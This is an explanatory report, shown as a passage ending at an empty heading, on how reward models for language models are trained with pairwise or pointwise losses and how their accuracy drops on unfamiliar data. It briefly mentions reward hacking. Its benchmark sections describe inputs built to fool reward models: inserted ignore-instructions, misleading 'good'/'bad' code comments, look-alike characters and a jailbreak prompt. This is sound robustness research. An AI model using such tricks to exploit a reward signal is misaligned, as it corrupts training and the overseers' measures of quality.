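# How reward models perform on out-of-distribution data, and why pairwise and pointwise training can generalise differently

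## What is a reward model, and what do pairwise and pointwise mean?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response, usually written by a large language model, and returns a number meant to reflect the response's quality. No formula can measure the quality of an answer to an open question, but people can compare or rate example responses, and developers can fit a model to those judgements. The fitted model can then score far more responses than people could read.

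Most of those responses differ from the ones that people judged. Data is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or process than the training data, and in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same one. A reward model may rank OOD responses less accurately, and the size of the drop in accuracy may depend on what developers trained the model to predict. Pairwise training teaches it to predict which of two responses is better, while pointwise training teaches it to predict each response's own rating or label.

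The usual pairwise method uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns from people's comparisons of its behaviour. OpenAI's InstructGPT work in 2022 then made RLHF a common step in building chat assistants.

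### How developers build and use one

A language model turns the text it has processed into a long vector of numbers, and its last layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. The most common reward model, as Lambert describes it in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, instead uses a small added linear layer to convert the vector into a single number. The model processes the prompt and the whole response, and the added layer's output at the final token is the score, r(x, y) = w·h + b, where x is the prompt, y the response, h the vector at the final token, and w and b are learned weights. Training adjusts the added layer and usually some or all of the network beneath it.

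Reward models can also be implicit or generative. An implicit reward model has no added layer and computes its score from a language model's probabilities for the response, while a generative one writes a judgement in words. Some models also score each step of a solution separately, but this report focuses on scores for complete responses.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, sort the uses of reward models into three groups. In reinforcement learning, the reward model supplies the training signal for the policy, the language model being trained. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

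Best-of-n needs no further training of the policy. The policy samples n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

y* = the response among y₁, …, yₙ for which r(x, y) is largest.

A larger n gives more chances of drawing a strong response, but also more chances of drawing one that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that when the reward model is flawed, picking the top-scoring response can worsen reward hacking, which is the exploitation of errors in the reward.

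The remaining use is data filtering. Developers score candidate training examples and keep the high-scoring ones, or check whether the "chosen" responses in a dataset score above the "rejected" ones. They often use one model for several of these purposes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models after their initial pretraining, used a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, both to score candidate preference datasets and as the reward in reinforcement learning.

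### Why the data is always unfamiliar

Prompts change because developers apply a reward model to questions that its makers never collected. *Rufus-Air* reports that its reward model could not consistently evaluate the policy's responses to HelpSteer3's instructions, which were broader and more complex. Yet of the datasets scored, HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap between chosen and rejected responses, which seemed to suggest that the model could judge the dataset well.

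Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the usual training method changes the responses that a reward model scores. Developers sample pairs of responses from an initial policy, people label them, and the reward model learns from those labels. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and with every update its responses look less like the labelled ones. The reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls.

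They illustrate this with a toy problem in which each response is a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface over it. A small neural network learned the reward from comparisons of points drawn from the initial policy. It ranked such points well, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. More labels from the initial policy would not necessarily help. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly (misspecification), the best fit to the old responses is generally not the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited data.

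The shift is unavoidable, but accuracy does not always collapse. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and checked it against an answer key on all 25,600 responses that a small policy produced during each training run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. These were short runs on questions with checkable answers, which is an easier setting than open-ended chat.

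### Three losses

A loss is the quantity that training minimises. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and people prefer A. They rate A at 4 and B at 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and they judge A acceptable and B unacceptable. The reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0.

**Bradley–Terry loss.** The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score turns this into a function of the score difference:

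P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the preference people expressed. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the model gives a probability of 0.731 that people prefer A. The loss is 0.313 if they did prefer A and 1.313 if they preferred B. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same results, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt (a prompt offset) doesn't change the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences. It also argues that comparisons are practical to collect because a rater may know which of two responses is better without being able to say whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

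**Squared-error regression** uses the rating as the target, and the loss is (score − rating)². For A that is (2.0 − 4)² = 4, and for B it is (1.0 − 3)² = 4. The scores are in the right order and the right distance apart, so the whole loss comes from both being 2 points too low.

**Binary classification.** Here σ(r) is the probability that a single response is acceptable, or correct, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. A is acceptable and scores 2.0, so its probability is 0.881 and its loss is 0.127. B is not acceptable but scores 1.0, so the model gives it a 0.731 probability of being acceptable, and its loss is 1.313. Training would push B's score down past zero, even though B already ranks below A. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that this loss is typical for models that check solutions to reasoning problems, where the label records whether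 the final answer is right.

A different set of scores makes the contrast sharper. Suppose another reward model gives A 3.4 and B 3.5.

| | A = 2.0, B = 1.0 | A = 3.4, B = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the pair | correct | wrong |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.313 | 0.744 |
| Squared error, mean of A and B | 4.000 | 0.305 |
| Classification loss, mean of A and B | 0.720 | 1.781 |

Squared error is far lower for the scores that put the pair in the wrong order, so a model can improve on one loss while getting worse on another. This doesn't prove that regression ranks badly. The ratings are a full point apart, so if each score had been less than half a point from its rating, the order would have been right.

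The name "cross-entropy" can also mislead, because it describes both the Bradley–Terry loss, which trains a model to predict which of two responses people preferred, and the classification loss, which trains it to classify one response at a time. Some pairwise losses also use graded labels. Lambert gives the example of Llama 2, whose developers subtracted a margin from the score difference before applying σ, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. The margin comes from the labels, so the loss still depends on the two scores only through their difference.

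### What "pairwise" and "pointwise" refer to

Researchers use "pairwise" and "pointwise" to describe the labels people give, the training loss, and whether the model reads one response or two. These three often match, but they don't have to.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides both pointwise and pairwise labels for the same responses. Annotators read a prompt with two responses, rated each response on five-point scales, and then said which was better and by how much. They could declare both responses invalid but could not call them equal. The team trained regression models on the ratings and Bradley–Terry models on the preferences, with the same base model and the same kind of linear layer on top. Both kinds of model score one response at a time. The team also trained a "Pairwise Justifier", which reads both responses together and writes a comparison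 before naming the better one.

Ratings and preferences from the same people carry different information. The difference between two ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90), but annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where both responses had the same helpfulness rating. Subtracting ratings to create preference labels loses these preferences, and Wang and colleagues report that such labels worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley–Terry models in their early experiments. Conversion in the other direction is also possible. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares Bradley–Terry models with classifiers for learning a reward from preferences.

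The loss and the input come apart in the most ordinary case of all. Bradley–Terry training needs two responses per example, but the finished model scores any single response by itself. It can do so because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a preference depends only on the separate quality of each response and not on any interaction between them. So the same model gets opposite names:

- *GRAM* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry loss a "pairwise ranking loss", while noting that the result is a scoring function for any response. *RewardAnything* (2025) likewise ties "pairwise" to training on chosen and rejected responses, and "pointwise" to prompting a model for scores or training it on regression-like tasks.
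- Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, train with the Bradley–Terry loss and call their model "pointwise", because it scores one image without needing another for comparison. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, also defines the words by how a model scores, and calls pointwise scoring the most widely used pattern.

A Bradley–Terry model learns from pairwise preference data but outputs its scores pointwise, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The claim that "pointwise models generalise better" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that models trained by regression generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, or that Bradley–Terry models generalise better than models that take both responses as input, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

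From here on, "pairwise" and "pointwise" describe only the training loss. A pairwise objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A pointwise objective compares each response's score with that response's own rating or label. A separate scorer scores each response on its own, whichever objective it was trained with. A joint scorer takes both responses as input together and outputs a preference.

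| Model | Label | Training loss | Reads | Name used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF reward model | preference | Bradley–Terry | one response | separate scorer, pairwise objective |
| Helpfulness regression model | rating | squared error | one response | separate scorer, pointwise objective |
| Answer checker | correct or incorrect | binary classification | one response | separate scorer, pointwise objective |
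| Pairwise Justifier | preference with written reasons | prediction of the written text | two responses | joint scorer |

Some models fit more than one of these categories. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a generative reward model that can read several responses at once and then write a separate score from 1 to 10 for each. They call it pointwise because each response gets its own score. For questions of generalisation, it is more like the joint scorers, because a response's score can depend on the other responses shown with it.

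### Pair accuracy

Ratings, preferences and correctness labels have different scales, so the losses above cannot serve as a common yardstick. Pair accuracy can. It is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting one half:

pair accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

Held-out pairs are pairs not used in training. If each tie counts as half, a model that ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly and ties on 4 has a pair accuracy of 72%. Random guessing scores about 50%. For a joint scorer, a pair counts as correct when the predicted preference matches the label.

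How ties are counted matters more for some models than for others. A linear layer rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but a model that writes whole numbers from 1 to 10 often does. If ties counted as errors, such a model would score lower on tied pairs than random guessing would. Liu, Wang and colleagues shuffle the responses before picking the one with the highest score, which gives a tied pair half credit on average.

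Pair accuracy is useful only if the labels for which response is "preferred" are reliable. Wang and colleagues take these labels from a public benchmark. Ackermann and colleagues take them from a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement, so their pair accuracy measures agreement with that model. Pair accuracy also ignores the size of the score gap, so a pair ranked correctly with a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly with a gap of 5.

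## How is a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data measured?

Researchers usually measure pair accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source and on pairs from a different source, then compare the two. The meaning of the gap depends on whether the prompts, the responses or the labels differ between the two sets.

### What can shift

Prompts shift when users ask about new subjects or write in another language or style. Responses shift when a different language model generates them, or when someone paraphrases, translates or reformats existing ones. Often both shift together, as when a developer applies a chat reward model to programming questions and answers.

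How unfamiliar a response is also depends on which language model the reward model was built on. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and ranked them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models. Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own family slightly higher than the other groups did, regardless of the preference data used in training. A test set whose responses all come from one language model may therefore favour reward models built on the same family.

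Labels can shift while the prompts and responses stay the same. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, includes 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, and a separate part that scores correctness. Visitors may prefer a polished answer that is wrong, and a reward model that predicts their votes well will then do badly on correctness. That isn't necessarily poor generalisation, since the model may have learned exactly the preferences in its training labels.

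### How researchers build the test sets

Separating the effect of new prompts from the effect of new responses takes a deliberate split. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, started from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 language models. They trained on two responses to each of 51,200 prompts and kept the other two for testing. Four new language models then answered both the training prompts and the unused ones, which gave four test sets:

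| | Responses from the original 17 models | Responses from four new models |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | in-domain | response-disjoint |
| Unused prompts | prompt-disjoint | mutual-disjoint |

A gold reward model labelled every pair, so the criterion stayed the same throughout. Hong and colleagues report accuracy for the in-domain set and Kendall's τ for the others, so comparing the results requires a common measure. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, pair accuracy = (1 + τ) / 2. Their Bradley–Terry model based on Qwen2.5-3B had an in-domain accuracy of 85.0%. Its τ was 0.705 on unused prompts (85.3% pair accuracy) and 0.587 when the responses were also new (79.4%). This drop of about a sixth in τ corresponds to a drop of about 6 points in pair accuracy.

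The unused prompts are a random part of the same dataset, so they are new to the model but not out-of-distribution. Accuracy on them shows whether the model depends on having seen a prompt before. Only the right-hand column of the table contains a distribution shift in the sense used here.

Another approach is to alter existing pairs. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both in an English summarisation dataset into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell more when the responses changed than when the prompts did. The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, and controlled the size of the shift by varying the probability of these edits. They warn that after heavy corruption the original preference may no longer hold.

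Fine-tuning a model on one dataset and testing it on another gives larger and less controlled shifts. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) did this for 69 pairs of datasets in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. Some pairs cover very different subjects, such as Python programming and US history. Others test for a particular failure, such as whether a model trained on ordinary instructions will prefer a wrong answer when the prompt offers $100 for it.

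Researchers can also choose test pairs that separate two models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models this way. For every two models, it selected the ten response pairs on which their score differences disagreed most, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the 450 selected pairs. Agreement with the judge ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%, and the ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. When two models disagree about a pair, one must be right and the other wrong, and the ten agreement rates do average almost exactly 50%. The method can therefore rank reward models, but the percentages aren't OOD accuracies and don't show how often any model errs on ordinary data.

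### The benchmarks in use

Most developers rely on published benchmarks. *RM-OPD* (2026), for instance, reports results on both RewardBench 2 and RMB.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five domains, each prompt has one correct and three incorrect responses, and a reward model gets credit only for scoring the correct one highest. Malik and colleagues labelled the responses differently in each domain. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate. For precise instruction following, a program checked whether responses met constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". For mathematics, the researchers checked every item by hand. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on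 these if it scores all the right answers above all the wrong ones, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers.

Random guessing scores 25% on the four-response questions, so these scores aren't pair accuracies. A model that ranks the correct response above any given incorrect one 80% of the time would choose correctly 51% of the time (0.8³) if the three comparisons were independent. They all involve the same correct response, so the true figure is usually higher, but still well below 80%. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original *RewardBench* (2024), which consists of pairs. Part of that drop comes from the change in scoring, so it doesn't measure the ID–OOD gap alone.

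*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of requests, with real users' prompts sorted into 37 scenarios for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. The responses came from 14 language models. GPT-4 listed the features that a good response to each prompt should have, then rated every response on a five-point scale. Two responses could form a pair only if their ratings differed, but by less than 2.5 points, which excluded the easiest comparisons. The benchmark has more than 18,000 pairs, plus best-of-n lists in which the best response must outscore at least two worse ones.

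In a sample of pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's preference 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Because RMB's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, a reward model trained on GPT-4 ratings may have an advantage on RMB that is unrelated to its loss, which would make it harder to compare training objectives.

reWordBench tests altered inputs. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 transformations to pairs from the original RewardBench, all meant to leave the better response unchanged. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate natural variation, including typos, paraphrases and errors from speech transcription, or target code, mathematics and safety. One transformation exploits a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the chosen response always puts its final answer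 in a box and the rejected one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the formats reveals whether a model was relying on the layout.

The reported result is the drop in pair accuracy on the pairs to which a transformation applies. Comparing each pair with its altered version has an advantage over comparing two unrelated datasets, because the underlying question stays the same. But the changes aren't always neutral. Paraphrasing can alter meaning, and adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code is closer to an attack than to ordinary variation. Scores from different papers may also come from different versions of the benchmark, since Wu and colleagues paraphrased with Llama 3 70B, while *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-4o.

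### Why the training set has to be known

Whether a benchmark is OOD depends on the training set. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on two preference datasets. The best model trained on the Skywork data scored 93.7% on Focus, a domain about staying on topic, and 62.9% on factuality. The best one trained on the Tulu data scored 71.3% on Focus and 74.3% on factuality. Development data counts as well. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops its evaluation method on 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains and tests it on the remaining cases, which is a fair held-out test but an in-distribution one.

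People outside the developer often can't check whether test data is unfamiliar to a reward model because, as LeVine and colleagues note, developers don't always release their training data. Even released training data can overlap with the test data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, and one of the models trained on it reached the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. According to the post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Nathan Lambert then found that the first version of the collection accidentally overlapped with RewardBench. The overlapping prompts came from Magpie, a synthetic dataset, and Lambert thought it likely that Meta had trained on some of them. The Skywork team released a second version without the examples that shared long word sequences with the benchmark.

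Matching word sequences misses rewritten questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a broader check on language-model training data, which looks for shared sequences of 8 and 13 words, measures similarity of meaning, and uses a language model to judge likely matches. The check compares only prompts, so passing it shows that a test set's prompts are new. The pairs may still not be OOD, because the test set can have the same response generators and annotators as the training data.

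When the training data is secret, researchers can alter the test instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes versions of benchmarks with slightly changed questions, which expose models that learned the original wording. Luo and colleagues rewrote their prompts for a similar reason. Wu and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a model that had only memorised RewardBench could score 100% on the original pairs and 0% on the transformed ones. A large drop can therefore mean that memorisation inflated the first score rather than that the model is unusually fragile.

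### The arithmetic of the gap

For one model,

ID–OOD gap = ID pair accuracy − OOD pair accuracy.

Both accuracies are estimates from a finite sample. If a model ranks a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). With 1,000 pairs and 75% accuracy, that is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 0.0137, or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72.3% to 77.7%.

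The gap between ID and OOD accuracy is less certain than either accuracy because it combines the sampling errors of both. Suppose the model scores 80% on 1,000 ID pairs and 75% on 1,000 different OOD pairs. The standard errors are 1.26 and 1.37 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.26² + 1.37²) = 1.86 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap is therefore 1.4 to 8.6 points.

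The formula assumes that pairs are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. RMB averages more than five pairs per prompt, and a model may get several of them wrong for the same reason. Resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs gives a more accurate confidence interval. Scores are also less precise in small domains. The precise instruction following domain in RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts, so a score of 40% has a standard error of 3.9 points, but the domain counts as much in the overall average as one with 495 prompts.

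Comparing two models is more precise if both rank the same pairs. Suppose model A scores 75.0% and model B scores 73.0%. If each ranked its own sample of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 points, as large as the difference itself. If they ranked the same pairs, the results might look like this:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 690 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 210 |

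The models are both right or both wrong on 900 pairs, so the difference in their accuracy comes entirely from the 60 pairs that only A ranked correctly and the 40 that only B did. If b and c are these two counts and n is the total number of pairs, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n, which here is 1.0 point. This paired comparison halves the uncertainty without extra labels, but it requires results for every item. Many papers don't publish these, although Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page provides them for 188 models.

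### When the gap misleads

Unfamiliar pairs can be harder or easier to judge than familiar ones. If each ID pair contains two good answers and each OOD pair contains a good answer and an obviously bad one, accuracy may be higher on the OOD pairs, making the gap negative. That would be little evidence that the model has generalised well.

Clymer and colleagues tried to separate task difficulty from poor generalisation by also fine-tuning models on the target data. They divided the source-trained model's accuracy on the target data by the target-trained model's accuracy. Suppose a source-trained model scores 66% on two target datasets. If target training reaches 70% on the first, the ratio is 0.94 and most of the errors are due to task difficulty. If it reaches 95% on the second, the ratio is 0.69 and most of the errors are due to poor generalisation. The target-trained accuracy is only an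 approximate upper limit, because target training can also teach new skills or shortcuts. They limited target training to 650 examples and removed known shortcuts from some datasets.

Label noise has a similar effect. If a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's own errors, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy.

If a model's true accuracy were 85% on both test sets, but 20% of the ID labels and 5% of the OOD labels were wrong, its measured accuracy would be 71.0% on ID data and 81.5% on OOD data. Label errors alone would produce this gap of −10.5 points. Label noise does vary this much between datasets. When a student checked samples from seven of Clymer and colleagues' datasets, the student agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average, but with only 61% for a dataset that used Reddit upvotes as its criterion.

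A single model's gap therefore can't establish that an objective generalises badly. A fairer comparison trains both objectives on the same prompts and responses, tests them on the same pairs, and takes the difference between their gaps:

(pairwise ID − pairwise OOD) − (pointwise ID − pointwise OOD).

If the OOD set is harder by the same number of points for both models, the extra difficulty cancels when their accuracy drops are compared. A difference in label noise between the ID and OOD sets doesn't fully cancel. Suppose the true accuracy on both sets is 90% for the pairwise model and 80% for the pointwise model. If the ID labels are perfect and 20% of the OOD labels are wrong, measured accuracy falls from 90% to 74% for the pairwise model and from 80% to 68% for the pointwise model. The pairwise model's drop is 4 points larger, although neither model has lost any true accuracy.

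A model can also have a smaller gap but be less accurate on unfamiliar data. On the safety part of reWordBench, Wu and colleagues cut the average drop in accuracy from 9.2 to 5.8 points by training a model to give paraphrases similar scores. But accuracy on the transformed pairs also fell, from 75.3% to 73.1%, because the new model was less accurate on the original pairs. A comparison of two training objectives therefore needs each model's accuracy on both the original and the transformed pairs, as well as the difference between the gaps.

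A change in the accuracy gap between two reward models from one test set to another is harder to measure than the accuracies themselves. If both models are scored on the same pairs and the gap has a standard error of 1.0 point on each test set, the change has a standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing that to 0.5 points would take about eight times as many pairs.

More pairs can't remove the variation between training runs. Changing the random seed changes the added layer's starting weights and often the order of the training data, so each seed produces a somewhat different model. Suppose four seeds give differences between the gaps of 1.5, −0.5, 2.5 and 0.5 points. The mean is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.65, and with so few runs the 95% interval is wide, from about −1 to 3. A single seed could have favoured either objective. Hong and colleagues trained with four seeds, which is better than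 one but still few. Comparing only the best run for each objective, chosen by OOD score, doesn't solve the problem because it favours whichever objective had more runs or more variable ones.

### What pair accuracy leaves out

Pair accuracy doesn't measure the size of the score gap, so it can fail to reflect changes that matter when the reward model is used. Wu and colleagues found transformations that barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically, and they thought these score changes could destabilise reinforcement learning.

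Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Doubling every score of a Bradley–Terry model can raise its confidence in a pair from 73% to 88% without changing which response it prefers. To measure calibration, LeVine and colleagues sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The average was 14.5% on the original English data, 20.0% with translated responses and 10.8% with translated prompts, where calibration improved even though accuracy fell slightly. The same calculation isn't a fair test of a regression model, because its score differences are in rating points and don't represent probabilities without a fitted conversion.

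Pair accuracy also doesn't measure whether scores are comparable across prompts. If a reward model adds 5 points to every response to one prompt, its pair accuracy is unchanged, but a developer who keeps all training examples with a score above 3 might then keep every response to that prompt, including the bad ones. Testing for this requires labels that mean the same thing across prompts, such as correctness or ratings on a common scale, rather than preferences between two responses to the same prompt.

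## How much accuracy do reward models lose on unfamiliar data?

Reward models lose anywhere from nothing to more than 80 percentage points of accuracy, depending on what changes. Typos, stray links and other small changes to the text usually lower accuracy by less than 5 points. Translation typically lowers it by 2 to 12 points, and moving a helpfulness model to another helpfulness dataset lowers it by 2 to 14. The largest drops come from edits that exploit a shortcut the model has learned, and from further training that leaves out a skill the model used to have.

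None of the experiments below trains the same model with both pairwise and pointwise objectives, so they measure how much accuracy drops on unfamiliar data but not which objective makes the drop larger.

### The first measurements

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a network with about 0.4 billion parameters. Its training data included the English summarisation dataset that they machine-translated for the test. Averaged over French, Spanish and German, its pair accuracy was:

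| | English summaries | Translated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| English source text | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| Translated source text | 70.3% | 64.4% |

Translating the prompt, which here is the text to summarise, lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. The second drop is almost a third of the model's original 22.3-point margin over random guessing.

Replacing words at random gave the same asymmetry. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected, possibly because the model judged summaries mostly by their own wording. A model that largely ignores the prompt loses little accuracy when the prompt changes, so a small loss under prompt shift doesn't necessarily mean the model generalises well.

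Mild random edits to the responses left the model more overconfident than heavy ones did. With mild edits, its accuracy fell faster than its confidence, whereas with heavy edits its confidence also fell and roughly matched its low accuracy.

Distance from the training data was a poor guide to how much accuracy a reward model loses. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer and colleagues found that LLaMA reward models generalised well across the most extreme changes of subject, but often failed when a prompt offered $100 or a free personal trainer for a wrong answer. *Generalization Analogies* attributes part of this pattern to a preference for low-perplexity responses, which are easy for a language model to predict. If the better answer is usually the more predictable one, this preference works in both history and programming, but it fails when the prompt asks for something unusual. Clymer and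 colleagues tried several techniques to improve generalisation on 15 of the distribution shifts, but accuracy stayed near or below chance on six of them.

### Rewording

Ten of the leading public models on RewardBench in December 2024 lost accuracy when Wu and colleagues reworded the benchmark's pairs to make reWordBench. Seven were separate scorers with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three were joint scorers with 8 or 70 billion. The table shows the ten models' average loss, in percentage points, for some of the changes. A negative loss means that accuracy rose, and the last three rows apply only to Python code.

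| Change | Mean loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Random Twitter handle added | −1 | −9 to 2 |
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 0 | −4 to 2 |
| One word deleted | 2 | −1 to 4 |
| One letter deleted from 30% of words | 3 | −5 to 11 |
| Preferred response pasted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 17 | 3 to 43 |
| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter 13 places | 22 | 5 to 64 |
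| Comment "bad" on every line of both responses | 2 | −22 to 20 |
| The other response's code added after the end of the function | 48 | 17 to 78 |
| Comment "bad" on correct code and "good" on incorrect code | 59 | 35 to 86 |

The misleading comments pushed eight of the ten models below random guessing. Putting "bad" on both responses lowered accuracy by only 2 points on average, so most of the drop came from the comments pointing to the wrong answer rather than from their mere presence.

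Paraphrasing is closer to the input a reward model gets in normal use. It reduced the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model from 91% to 75%, and that of Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge from 92% to 82%. Some changes that a person wouldn't notice reduced accuracy even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets, which changes the tokens the model receives, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90% to 59%.

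Being large did not reliably protect a model from losing accuracy. One prompt designed to make chatbots ignore their safety rules cut the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Meta judge on safety pairs from 91% to 8%, while Skywork's judge of the same size fell from 92% to 89%. The separate scorer with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Most of the negative losses (cases where accuracy rose) come from one model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B. Its accuracy on Python pairs rose from 70% to 91% when every line of both responses had the comment "bad". The comments can't have made it better at judging code, so its original score was probably an unreliable baseline.

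The public models differ in their training data, which makes their drops in accuracy hard to explain. Wu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with a rating for each response. Across all the transformations, its accuracy fell by 15.3 points on ordinary chat, 16.6 on difficult chat and 20.7 on mathematics and code. Paraphrasing alone lowered it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category. They trained this model by regression on the ratings, so sensitivity to rewording isn't confined to pairwise training.

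### Language

A reward model can rank responses well in two languages and still score responses in one much higher than in the other. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four prompted language-model judges on RewardBench and on professional translations of it into 22 languages. It compared the scores each model gave the same rejected responses in every language.

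The reward models gave their lowest average scores in English, and scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81). In one case, the researchers applied a single cut-off to safety responses in all languages. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed, although the model's pair accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

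Both results are possible because the language acts largely as a prompt offset, shifting the scores of both responses together. This leaves their order unchanged but can raise a bad response above a fixed cut-off. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the Skywork model gave the rejected response −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. It ranked the preferred response higher in both languages, but the cut-off removed the rejected response only in English.

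However, some responses gained more from translation than others, so correcting each language's scores by a constant reduced the differences in acceptance rates by only 60.9% on average. Uneven gains can also change which response in a pair scores higher.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues' figures show that all four reward models lose pair accuracy outside English, although the paper describes accuracy as uniformly high across languages. The averages below are simple means over the 22 languages other than English.

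| Reward model | Chat, English | Chat, other languages | Lowest chat score | Safety, English | Safety, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 98% | 96.5% | 90% (Chinese) | 92% | 84.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99% | 89.7% | 74% (Hebrew) | 93% | 86.7% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 88% | 80.7% | 70% (Japanese) | 93% | 84.5% |
| URM-Llama-8B | 97% | 85.2% | 56% (Hebrew) | 90% | 83.5% |

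The average loss on chat ranges from 1.5 to 11.8 points. In Hebrew, the loss depended heavily on the model, with URM falling almost to random guessing and BTRM losing one point. The models have different base models and training data, and either could explain the gap. Some of the loss may be unrelated to language, because any overfitting to the English RewardBench would inflate the English scores.

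### New datasets

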